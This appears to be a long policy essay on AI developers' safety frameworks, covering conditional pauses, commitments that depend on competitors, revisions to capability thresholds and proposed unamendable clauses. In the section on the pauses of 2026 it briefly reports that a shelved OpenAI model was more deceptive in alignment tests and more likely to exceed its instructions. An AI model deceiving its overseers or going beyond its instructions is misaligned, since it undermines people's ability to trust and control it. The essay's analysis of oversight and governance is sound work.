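In the earlier cost-benefit model, the value of locking this clause depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose that without the lock there is a 50% chance of a self-serving revision that would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, in which case locking it would do 40 units of harm. The lock's expected harm is then 4. If the company has a 60% chance of evading the clause, the expected benefit is 20, so the lock is clearly worthwhile. If a weak reviewer raises that chance to 90%, the benefit falls to 5, barely more than the harm. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest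 that a company should find a credible reviewer before it makes the link unamendable.

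## Locking a conditional pause

The clause proposed above for linking capability to safeguards relies on a conditional pause to settle what happens when a company cannot show that its safeguards are good enough. A pause could cost a company more than any other promise in a framework, and companies have found it the hardest promise to keep in the text.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures.

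GovAI note that even version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version made this exception much wider, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

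METR had suggested an exception of this kind in 2023. A company could carry on if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. The pledge made no exception for competition, but each company set its own thresholds and nobody could enforce it.

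Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise in February 2026, when version 3.0 turned it into a recommendation to the industry. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its remaining commitments don't cover.

Other companies have moved in the same direction.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
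| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays Critical after safeguards | 2025: halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, with room to relax them if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: the response "may involve" a hold |
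| Meta | 2025: don't release a high-risk model, and stop developing one with a critical risk it cannot mitigate | 2026: deploy a high-risk model with mitigations |

The Future of Life Institute also judged in its summer 2026 index that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges. The entry on OpenAI predates the rewrite the company began in August.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause would leave the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because the old policy limited only the risk from its own models, while the public is exposed to the combined risk from every developer. It adds that a company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

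In announcing the rewrite, the company added three more specific difficulties. The grey zone made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Its example was the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND calls "currently not possible".

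Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is to its credit, since a quiet redefinition would have been much harder to criticise.

Karnofsky goes further than the company. He never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal of safety frameworks, and he doubts that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather slow down if the others did too. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also argues that the leader in a race can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, so a company that falls behind loses influence over whether they do.

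He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances and has a private document describing them, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule.

### When a lone pause lowers the total risk

A small example shows what the collective action argument depends on. Developer A is careful and developer B is less so. Let *a* be the risk that A's models create if A carries on, and *b* the risk from B's models. If A pauses, its own risk disappears, but B's may grow by an amount *s*, because B attracts A's customers and investors or no longer has A's safety research to copy. There is also a chance *q* that B pauses too, in which case the risk from both falls to zero. A's pause lowers the expected total when

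(1 − *q*)(*b* + *s*) < *a* + *b*

If B will certainly carry on, *q* is zero and the condition becomes *s* < *a*. The table uses invented numbers, with *b* equal to 4 throughout.

| Assumption | Total risk if A carries on | Total risk if A pauses |
|---|---|---|
| B is unaffected (*a* = 2, *s* = 0) | 6 | 4 |
| B becomes more dangerous (*a* = 2, *s* = 3) | 6 | 7 |
| The same, with a 20% chance that B pauses too | 6 | 5.6 |
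| B becomes more dangerous, but A's model lacks adequate safeguards (*a* = 5, *s* = 3) | 9 | 7 |

A cannot justify continuing merely by being more careful than B. In the first row, A's models are half as risky as B's, and the pause still helps. The pause does harm only if it increases the risk from B by more than it reduces the risk from A, so the result depends on how we assume B will react.

The last row shows a weakness in Anthropic's argument. A conditional pause begins only when the company's own model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, which is when *a* is likely to be high. A company that compares its usual, well-protected models with its rival's will therefore underestimate what the pause would achieve. In the grey zone, however, the company doesn't know how large *a* is.

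The length of the pause also matters. Six weeks would barely change B's position, but Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's later security requirements might mean stopping for years. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) therefore defends a limited version in which one company stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if nobody follows.

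To adapt the example, suppose a short pause adds only 0.3 to B's risk, and A resumes if B doesn't join. The total is then 6.3 if the attempt fails and zero if it succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 5%, whereas an open-ended pause with *s* at 3 needs a chance of about 14%. With several rivals, all would have to join, and the chance of that could be very small.

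*Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, from The Next Web, reports that in June Anthropic accepted that a lone pause would be easier to arrange but expected it mostly to give the lead to whoever kept going. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) instead wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Both positions are compatible with the example because they rest on different estimates of how others would respond.

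### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that coincide with automation doubling the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that the risk is contained, and to delay as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
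| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

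Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first. The first commitment partly addresses this, because a company with a clear lead would still have to wait at the highest threshold. His complaint still holds below that threshold, where no commitment to delay applies.

The first two conditions also do not cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a lead clear enough to trigger the first commitment would be unusual. The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

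Verification is harder still, because Anthropic would need to know what its rivals had built but not released, how they protected it, and whether their arguments for its safety were sound. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Karnofsky thinks the commitments mainly signal intentions and could do little good or harm. He did not want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, since that could commit it to something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea.

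Anthropic therefore has no duty to wait whenever it can't tell whether it is ahead, and it has no reason to look very hard. A drafter could reverse this for a limited period by requiring the company to wait while someone tries to find out.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access at several developers could report whether each had adequate safeguards without passing on trade secrets. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry, but encouraging these steps does not establish a working system of inspection.

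Another problem, which Irving identifies, is that a company may not agree more readily to pause *if others do* than to pause alone. A conditional promise requires it to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies seldom do.

### Making the exit cost something

An escape clause can be too easy to use or too hard. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models this problem for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and it incurs a penalty if it overrules the banker. The appointment achieves nothing if there is no penalty, but the banker may do great damage in a crisis if overruling is impossible. The best penalty lies between these extremes. The banker then acts independently in ordinary times and, when a severe shock arrives, gives way just enough to avoid being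 overruled.

Suppose going ahead is worth 10 to a developer under ordinary commercial pressure and 50 in a real emergency. If leaving the pause costs 30, the developer would wait under ordinary pressure and go ahead in the emergency. But if commercial pressure also made going ahead worth 50, no fixed cost could separate the two cases. That could easily happen at a company whose next model is worth billions of dollars.

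Anthropic's old exception had a deterrent of roughly this kind, because using it would have required the company to admit publicly that AI had become dangerous and that it was contributing to the danger. Anthropic never made that admission. It amended the policy before it needed the exception, which turned out to be easier. An escape clause that is hard to use therefore needs a lock more than most rules do, since a company that can rewrite the clause will compare the difficulty of using it with the difficulty of amending it.

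Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise until Anthropic had to invoke the exception, and he doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. But he expected that in the political climate of early 2026 nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap commitments once they became inconvenient. So he preferred to revise the policy early and openly. Mowshowitz, who is much more critical of the change, agrees that announcing it early was better than silently revising the policy just before a release.

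In Lohmann's model, everyone can see when the government overrules the central banker. A developer, however, can avoid the penalty for invoking the exception by insisting that its safeguards are adequate. A larger penalty discourages the company from going ahead, but also from admitting that it has a problem.

### What the old promise was worth

The critics base their case on what people believed while the promise was in force. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy drew clear lines and was not claiming they would never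 move.

Some of these critics had implicitly accepted Anthropic building frontier models on the condition, stated in its policy, that it would stop if it could not build them safely. To them, removing the pause changed the whole policy. Chris Painter of METR had the more practical worry that, without fixed tripwires, danger might rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

GovAI's researchers give a mixed verdict on the rewrite. They first reacted rather negatively because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new transparency measures.

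They came to support the change after comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk; or drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because they had already thought a real pause unlikely and knew the promise had always had an exception.

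GovAI's judgement of the choice Anthropic faced in February is fair, but its list leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept a short pause as the default and made the exit from it public and difficult. GovAI worries that under the second option a company will understate its contribution to the risk, which is a reason to have an outsider judge how large that contribution is.

### The pauses of 2026

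On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The decision complicated the view that no company would hold back alone. The model had done badly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson notes that OpenAI had also recently paused the development of models over similar concerns.

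Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but finds it worrying that a private company had to make it. OpenAI had said something similar in June: that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic's turn came on 30 November, and news accounts disagreed about what it had paused. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training. Johnson reported a six-week delay in releasing the latest model. Amodei's essay, which all three were covering, describes three separate measures:

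- Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the *general release* of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. The quoted passages give no length for this pause.
- It delayed the *full internal deployment* of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

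The six-week delay therefore applies only to pretraining, but Johnson's opening doesn't distinguish between the three measures. The essay announced all three measures that day but describes them as decisions already made. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph on pretraining, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also says Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

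This looks much like the promise that Anthropic withdrew. The company decided that its next model needed better safeguards and delayed training until it could improve them. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is good evidence that a leading company can bear a short unilateral pause, so a rule requiring one looks less burdensome. It also suggests that other developers may be more willing to hold back than Karnofsky assumed in February.

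It is weaker evidence that companies will pause when they should. Outsiders see the pauses that companies announce but not the times they considered pausing and went ahead. Both companies acted in a year of serious security incidents and strong public feeling against AI, and either could reverse its decision at any time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a sham. Nobody outside the company could check, because Anthropic had not defined in advance what a pause involves or when it ends.

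Amodei also announced an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

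Johnson reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is open to limits on the computing power used for AI research but is more enthusiastic about a law that would block the training and deployment of new models until developers have the corresponding safeguards. A federal centre could decide when a pause is justified. Amodei therefore supports a conditional pause that binds every developer by law, while Anthropic declines to promise one alone, which is consistent with the collective action argument.

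### Three things a company could lock

| Option | What the company promises | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | To wait until its safeguards are adequate, whatever rivals do | It could last for years and raise the total risk | Don't lock |
| Contingent pause | To wait for a fixed period, and longer if rivals hold back too | Someone has to see inside the rivals | Adopt now, lock once a monitor exists |
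| Duty to decide and declare | To wait, or to say publicly that it is going ahead without adequate safeguards | It doesn't stop the company | Lock |

An unconditional pause is unsuitable for locking mainly because its value depends on how rivals react. Informed people disagree about how they would react, and the evidence changed noticeably between February and November, but a lock would keep one answer in place for years.

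The duty to declare is useful whether a lone pause would be reckless or essential, because people who hold either view can want to know when a company is going ahead without adequate protection. The company can always comply with it. Anthropic already promises something close to this duty. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge significant absolute risks. If Anthropic relies on a marginal-risk argument, they must also compare its rivals' models and safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. But the reports appear every three to six months, so Anthropic may admit a risk some time after deciding to proceed, and its board can remove the duty by amendment.

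> Whenever the company cannot show that its protection contains the danger from a model, it stops training the model, using it and offering it to others, unless the board has approved a declaration that the company is going ahead without adequate protection. In the declaration, the company states what the model could do, which safeguards are missing, how much danger it thinks remains, why going ahead is better than waiting, and what would make it stop. If the company cites what competitors are doing as a reason, it gives its evidence about them and explains why its own pause would not reduce the total danger. Before going ahead, the company gives the declaration to its staff, the Trust, the outside reviewer and the public authority responsible for AI safety. It publishes the declaration within fourteen days, with the directors' votes and any comments by the reviewer. It may withhold only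 details that the law forbids it to publish or that would help someone cause serious harm. A declaration covers one model and lapses after ninety days. While it is in force, the company tells every customer for that model that the protection is inadequate. Nobody may amend, suspend or remove this clause, including this sentence, and any document that replaces this framework must contain it.

The notice to customers is meant to deter the company from using the exit. A drafter who wanted a stronger deterrent could require the company to pay part of the model's revenue into an independent safety fund, which would be a form of the money-burning that Ambrus and Egorov describe. The amount should remain amendable, because nobody knows in advance how large a payment would deter a company without also making it hide the problem.

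The clause's main weakness is that a company can avoid a declaration by claiming that inadequate safeguards are adequate. It would work much better alongside the clause linking capability to safeguards, whose proposed outside reviewer would decide disputed cases. Declarations could also become so routine, with every company issuing one for every model, that customers and officials might stop reading them, and the ninety-day limit would do little more than create paperwork. Even then, the public would have a signed record that the whole industry was working without adequate protection, which would be useful to a legislator considering Amodei's proposal.

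Under the contingent pause, the company must first wait sixty days without knowing whether others will join. If they don't, it can resume, following Irving's idea.

> If the company cannot show that its protection contains the danger from a model, it stops training that model and any more capable one for sixty days. During that time it neither releases the model nor uses it for research on more capable models. It may continue safety work and offer products based on earlier models. On the first day it publishes exactly which activities have stopped and invites the developers listed in the annex to stop the same activities. An independent monitor confirms that the company has stopped and reports on each listed developer. The pause continues as long as the monitor finds that every listed developer has either stopped or has adequate protection. If the monitor finds otherwise, or cannot tell,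 the company may resume after the sixty days, but only by making the declaration described above. The pause ends early if the outside reviewer accepts that the company's protection is adequate. The monitor may shorten it if waiting would create a serious and immediate danger.

Sixty days is somewhat longer than the delay Anthropic has already accepted, and a company could choose another figure. Irving points out that a company can pause more easily if it defines the pause to fit its existing teams and projects. The clause therefore leaves the definition to the company. Because this makes the pause harder to compare with a rival's, the clause also requires the company to publish the details and let the monitor check them.

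If the annex listed every capable developer in the world, at least one would almost certainly refuse, and the company would resume after sixty days each time. A shorter list might omit the competitor most likely to exploit the pause. Competition law may also restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products, so a coordinated pause might need a government's approval. Inviting companies publicly and having each decide separately would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

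The second clause has no sentence forbidding amendment. Unless several developers give a monitor access, the clause would only ever produce a lone sixty-day delay followed by a declaration, and the company might have to repeat this for every new model. The company should first try the clause in the amendable part of its framework. It could forbid amendment once a monitor has worked inside at least two rival developers and reported publicly on a pause.

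## What must stay open to revision

The sixty days in the contingent pause could as easily be fifty or ninety, and a company that tries the clause will probably find that another number works better. Most details in a framework are like this. Anthropic has explained most of its revisions since 2023, so its changelog is a good record of how such details become outdated. It also shows that companies often find good reasons to revise a rule around the time the rule becomes inconvenient.

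### Threshold definitions

Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the trigger to a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare the ASL-3 safeguards sooner, but would not have to apply them immediately. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger before it understood the threats well, and that it no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards. That explanation is plausible, and the same revision added a threshold for automated AI research. But the changelog cites no experiment or incident behind the change.

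The threshold for automated research has been hard to define. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning and called the change a clarification.

The two meanings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing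 power for experiments matter about equally, so labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. On this rough model, a company whose researchers had doubled their output would still be well below the threshold.

In July Anthropic revised the definition again to clarify how it applies when AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. In a hypothetical case, progress would fall to 0.6 times its old pace without AI, but AI raises it to 1.2 times. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but only slightly faster than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress only with what it would be without AI. The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. It must also now seem likely, rather than just possible, that continuing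 the trend would produce even greater acceleration. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress would not show that this had begun.

The new definition took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week later had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The July wording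 therefore postponed that conclusion by four months at most. Anthropic had good reason to remove the ambiguities, but both times it chose the definition that was harder to meet, while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In April it covered models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May a model must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new version considers only one route to a weapon. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern", which leaves unclear whether the threshold is now higher or lower overall.

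### Tests and testing intervals

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. It also dropped some fixed numbers, including a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, between current models and dangerous ones. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right margin.

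That was probably true, but Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. It had therefore removed a requirement it was already failing to meet.

An affirmative case is stricter than a fixed test in one respect, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but it depends much more on the quality of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

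The same 2024 revision changed the testing interval. Anthropic had promised to retest a model after every three months of improvements made after its main training, and it extended this to six months. It said the shorter interval made staff test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The company had also just finished a round of tests three days late. Three months is a large extension to make after a three-day delay, though Anthropic itself disclosed the delay and thought the extra days had improved the tests.

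Intervals can also become too long. Since July, Anthropic has allowed its Risk Reports to describe its models as they were up to thirty days before publication. Mowshowitz says this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems quite long. A company that locked an interval in 2024 could easily have chosen one that was too short for careful testing at the time but is too long for the current pace of progress.

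### Safeguards, security levels and the list of risks

When Anthropic described its planned safeguards in October 2024, it called the plans non-binding. It suggested that a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, could scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the company had locked those model names into its policy, it would now have to screen conversations with outdated models.

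The right level of security depends on who might steal a model. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth of RAND's security levels, but it would not count states in a credible international safety regime as threats. A treaty could therefore justify lowering the requirement.

Anthropic's decision on 14 May 2025 to exclude more insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard is harder to defend. It called the change a minor revision to a footnote and activated ASL-3 protections eight days later. Anthropic could have argued that these insiders added little risk back when it wrote the standard. Perhaps its staff read the footnote closely only when they had to comply with it, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic being unable to meet the old standard or unwilling to pay for it.

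The list of risks has changed as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. The current policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none for radiological or nuclear weapons. A locked list would have kept the older weapons categories and prevented Anthropic from adding misalignment. The company should therefore be able to add a risk at any time, but need a much better reason to remove one.

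### Target dates

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of becoming better, by 1 January 2027, at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap two weeks later. The archive still shows the original wording and date. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the goal at the outset because it was a research problem. If the research had gone badly, a deadline that could not be changed would have encouraged the company to declare the work finished anyway.

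Anthropic has also abandoned a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It recorded this decision in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. The explanation is reasonable, but less than two months later Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the promise would have required it to have the ASL-4 tests ready by then.

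### Telling learning from weakening

Mowshowitz points out that a company that could never loosen its rules would have to write lax ones from the start. He thinks good evidence justifies loosening a rule, but that the evidence should be much stronger when a model is about to trigger it. Four checks can help directors, trustees or outside reviewers apply this idea.

- **Evidence:** the company names something it has learned since it wrote the old rule, such as a test result or an incident. An argument it could have made at the start counts for less.
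- **Timing:** the company publishes its reason before the rule applies to any model it has built or is training.
- **Comparison:** the company applies the old and new rules to its current models and publishes any difference in the protection they would receive.
- **Symmetry:** the company tightens its rules just as readily when the evidence points that way.

The first three checks apply to individual revisions.

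| Revision | Evidence | Timing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint, October 2024 | None cited | Months before any model needed ASL-3 | Says that ASL-3 is unnecessary at this level |
| Testing interval doubles, October 2024 | A year's experience of testing | After a missed deadline | None |
| ASL-3 security excludes more insiders, May 2025 | None cited | Eight days before ASL-3 applied | Argues that these insiders add little risk |
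| Automated research threshold changes, July 2026 | None cited, though the old definition had a gap | A week before the date on which METR thinks models may have crossed it | None |

None of these revisions passes all three checks. That does not prove bad faith, and the July revision shows that a company sometimes has to correct a definition without new evidence. But a trustee who ran the checks would have had reason to ask for a comparison or to insist that the change apply only to later models.

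Symmetry between loosening and tightening is visible only over a longer period. Zhu found that companies weakened or removed commitments much more often than they strengthened them, but this alone does not show that they were failing to learn. If a company deliberately makes its rules strict where it is uncertain, what it learns will mostly justify loosening them. Cases where the evidence called for a stricter rule are more revealing, and the cyberattack skills of Mythos Preview, described above, were one such case. Anthropic changed two other thresholds between April and July 2026, but it still has none for cyberattacks.

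### Non-regression clauses

In its non-regression clause, Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures" against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It sets a baseline for only one safeguard, its filters, which must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic can therefore adopt better filters without amending the policy.

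The difficulty is deciding whether two measures are equal. Suppose the old filter stops 95% of attacks that use known tricks and 80% of attacks that use new ones. Its replacement stops 99% and 70%. If *x* is the share of attacks that use new tricks, the new filter is better when

0.99(1 − *x*) + 0.70*x* > 0.95(1 − *x*) + 0.80*x*

which means when *x* is below about 29%. Nobody knows what future attackers will do, so a company that prefers the cheaper filter can choose an estimate that favours it. An outside reviewer should therefore set the assumptions, ideally before seeing how each filter performs, and test both filters with attacks that the company has not seen. If the result is unclear, the company can run both filters until the reviewer is satisfied. This would be reasonable for software but could be very expensive for physical security.

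Small losses can also accumulate. If each new filter stops 5% fewer attacks than the last, and the reviewer accepts the difference as measurement error, the tenth replacement will stop about 60% as many attacks as the original. The reviewer should compare each replacement with the original as well as with its predecessor.

The clause should cover where a safeguard operates as well as how well it works, because a filter gives no protection where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer who compared only the quality of two filters would not have noticed that the filters were off on those platforms.

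Even a perfect comparison keeps only the measure constant while attackers improve, and Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety against people who keep adapting. A danger can also turn out to be smaller than the company thought, in which case the clause keeps an unnecessary safeguard in place. A drafter could let the outside reviewer release the company from the clause in that case, based on published evidence.

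### Scheduled review

A company can also agree to reconsider its parameters on fixed dates and to loosen them only then. This makes it harder to change a rule during a dispute about a particular model. If the company misses a review, the old values stay in force.

The date for reviewing thresholds should not depend on the company's own progress. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. An upgrade is a natural time to look at the next thresholds, but it is also when the rules begin to burden the company more.

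Reviewing parameters on a fixed schedule avoids this problem but can be too slow. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress below the required factor of two, but by 10 November it had decided that the threshold had been met. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. The company should therefore be free to tighten a parameter at any time but have to wait for a scheduled review to loosen one.

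A developer could still hold back a model that would struggle to meet the current rule until just after a review that it expected to loosen the rule. The capability and safeguards clause would make this tactic less useful, because it includes a rule on models already in training.

### Changes within a pre-approved range

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device usually has to apply for permission again, which is a poor fit for AI software that improves with each retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers the option of a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

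The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and it plans to retrain the software for new types of scanner. The protocol might specify which scans the company will use for testing and how accurate the new version must be. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to make the software detect tumours, because that would change the device's purpose.

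An AI developer could write a similar plan for replacing a biology test. The developer would run the old and new tests on the same models, publish both results, and act on the more worrying result for six months. The plan for a testing interval could simply be a range of one to six months.

The FDA's system works partly because the manufacturer does not authorise its own plan. A developer that approved its own range could make it so wide that it restricted nothing. Measurement is also easier in medicine, where the company can compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses. AI developers have no comparable set of confirmed catastrophes, so it is harder for them to show that a new test is as good as the old one.

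A plan also cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw, so each one needs a new decision. A developer could plan to replace a biology test, but Anthropic could hardly have planned in February for the question about slowing progress that led it to redefine automated research in July.

### Which device suits which parameter

| Parameter | How the company may change it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold definitions | By a fresh decision, with the old and new wording applied to current models | Outside reviewer |
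| Tests | Under a pre-approved plan, with both tests run for a time | Outside reviewer |
| Testing intervals | Within a pre-approved range | Anyone, if the company publishes the dates |
| Named safeguards | Under a non-regression clause | Independent testers |
| Security levels | Up at any time, down only at a scheduled review | Security auditors |
| List of risks | Additions at any time, removals only at a scheduled review | Outside reviewer |
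| Target dates | At any time, with the original date and the reason kept on display | Anyone |

A company without an outside reviewer can use only part of this table. Outsiders can check intervals and target dates themselves, so the company could restrict those straight away. It would be judging its own changes to the other parameters, so the most it could usefully promise is to publish the comparison and let others criticise it.

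## Where to write the lock so that it holds

Every clause proposed above for locking forbids anyone to amend or remove it and requires any replacement framework to contain it. A board that ignored those words would break its own rule, but the rule would disappear with the old framework, and nobody outside the company could restore it. A lock holds only if someone the company cannot overrule has the power to enforce it, which depends on where the company writes the lock.

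### Five places for a lock

| Place | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | Nobody outside, unless a statute makes the current text binding | The board | Rules on trial, such as the contingent pause |
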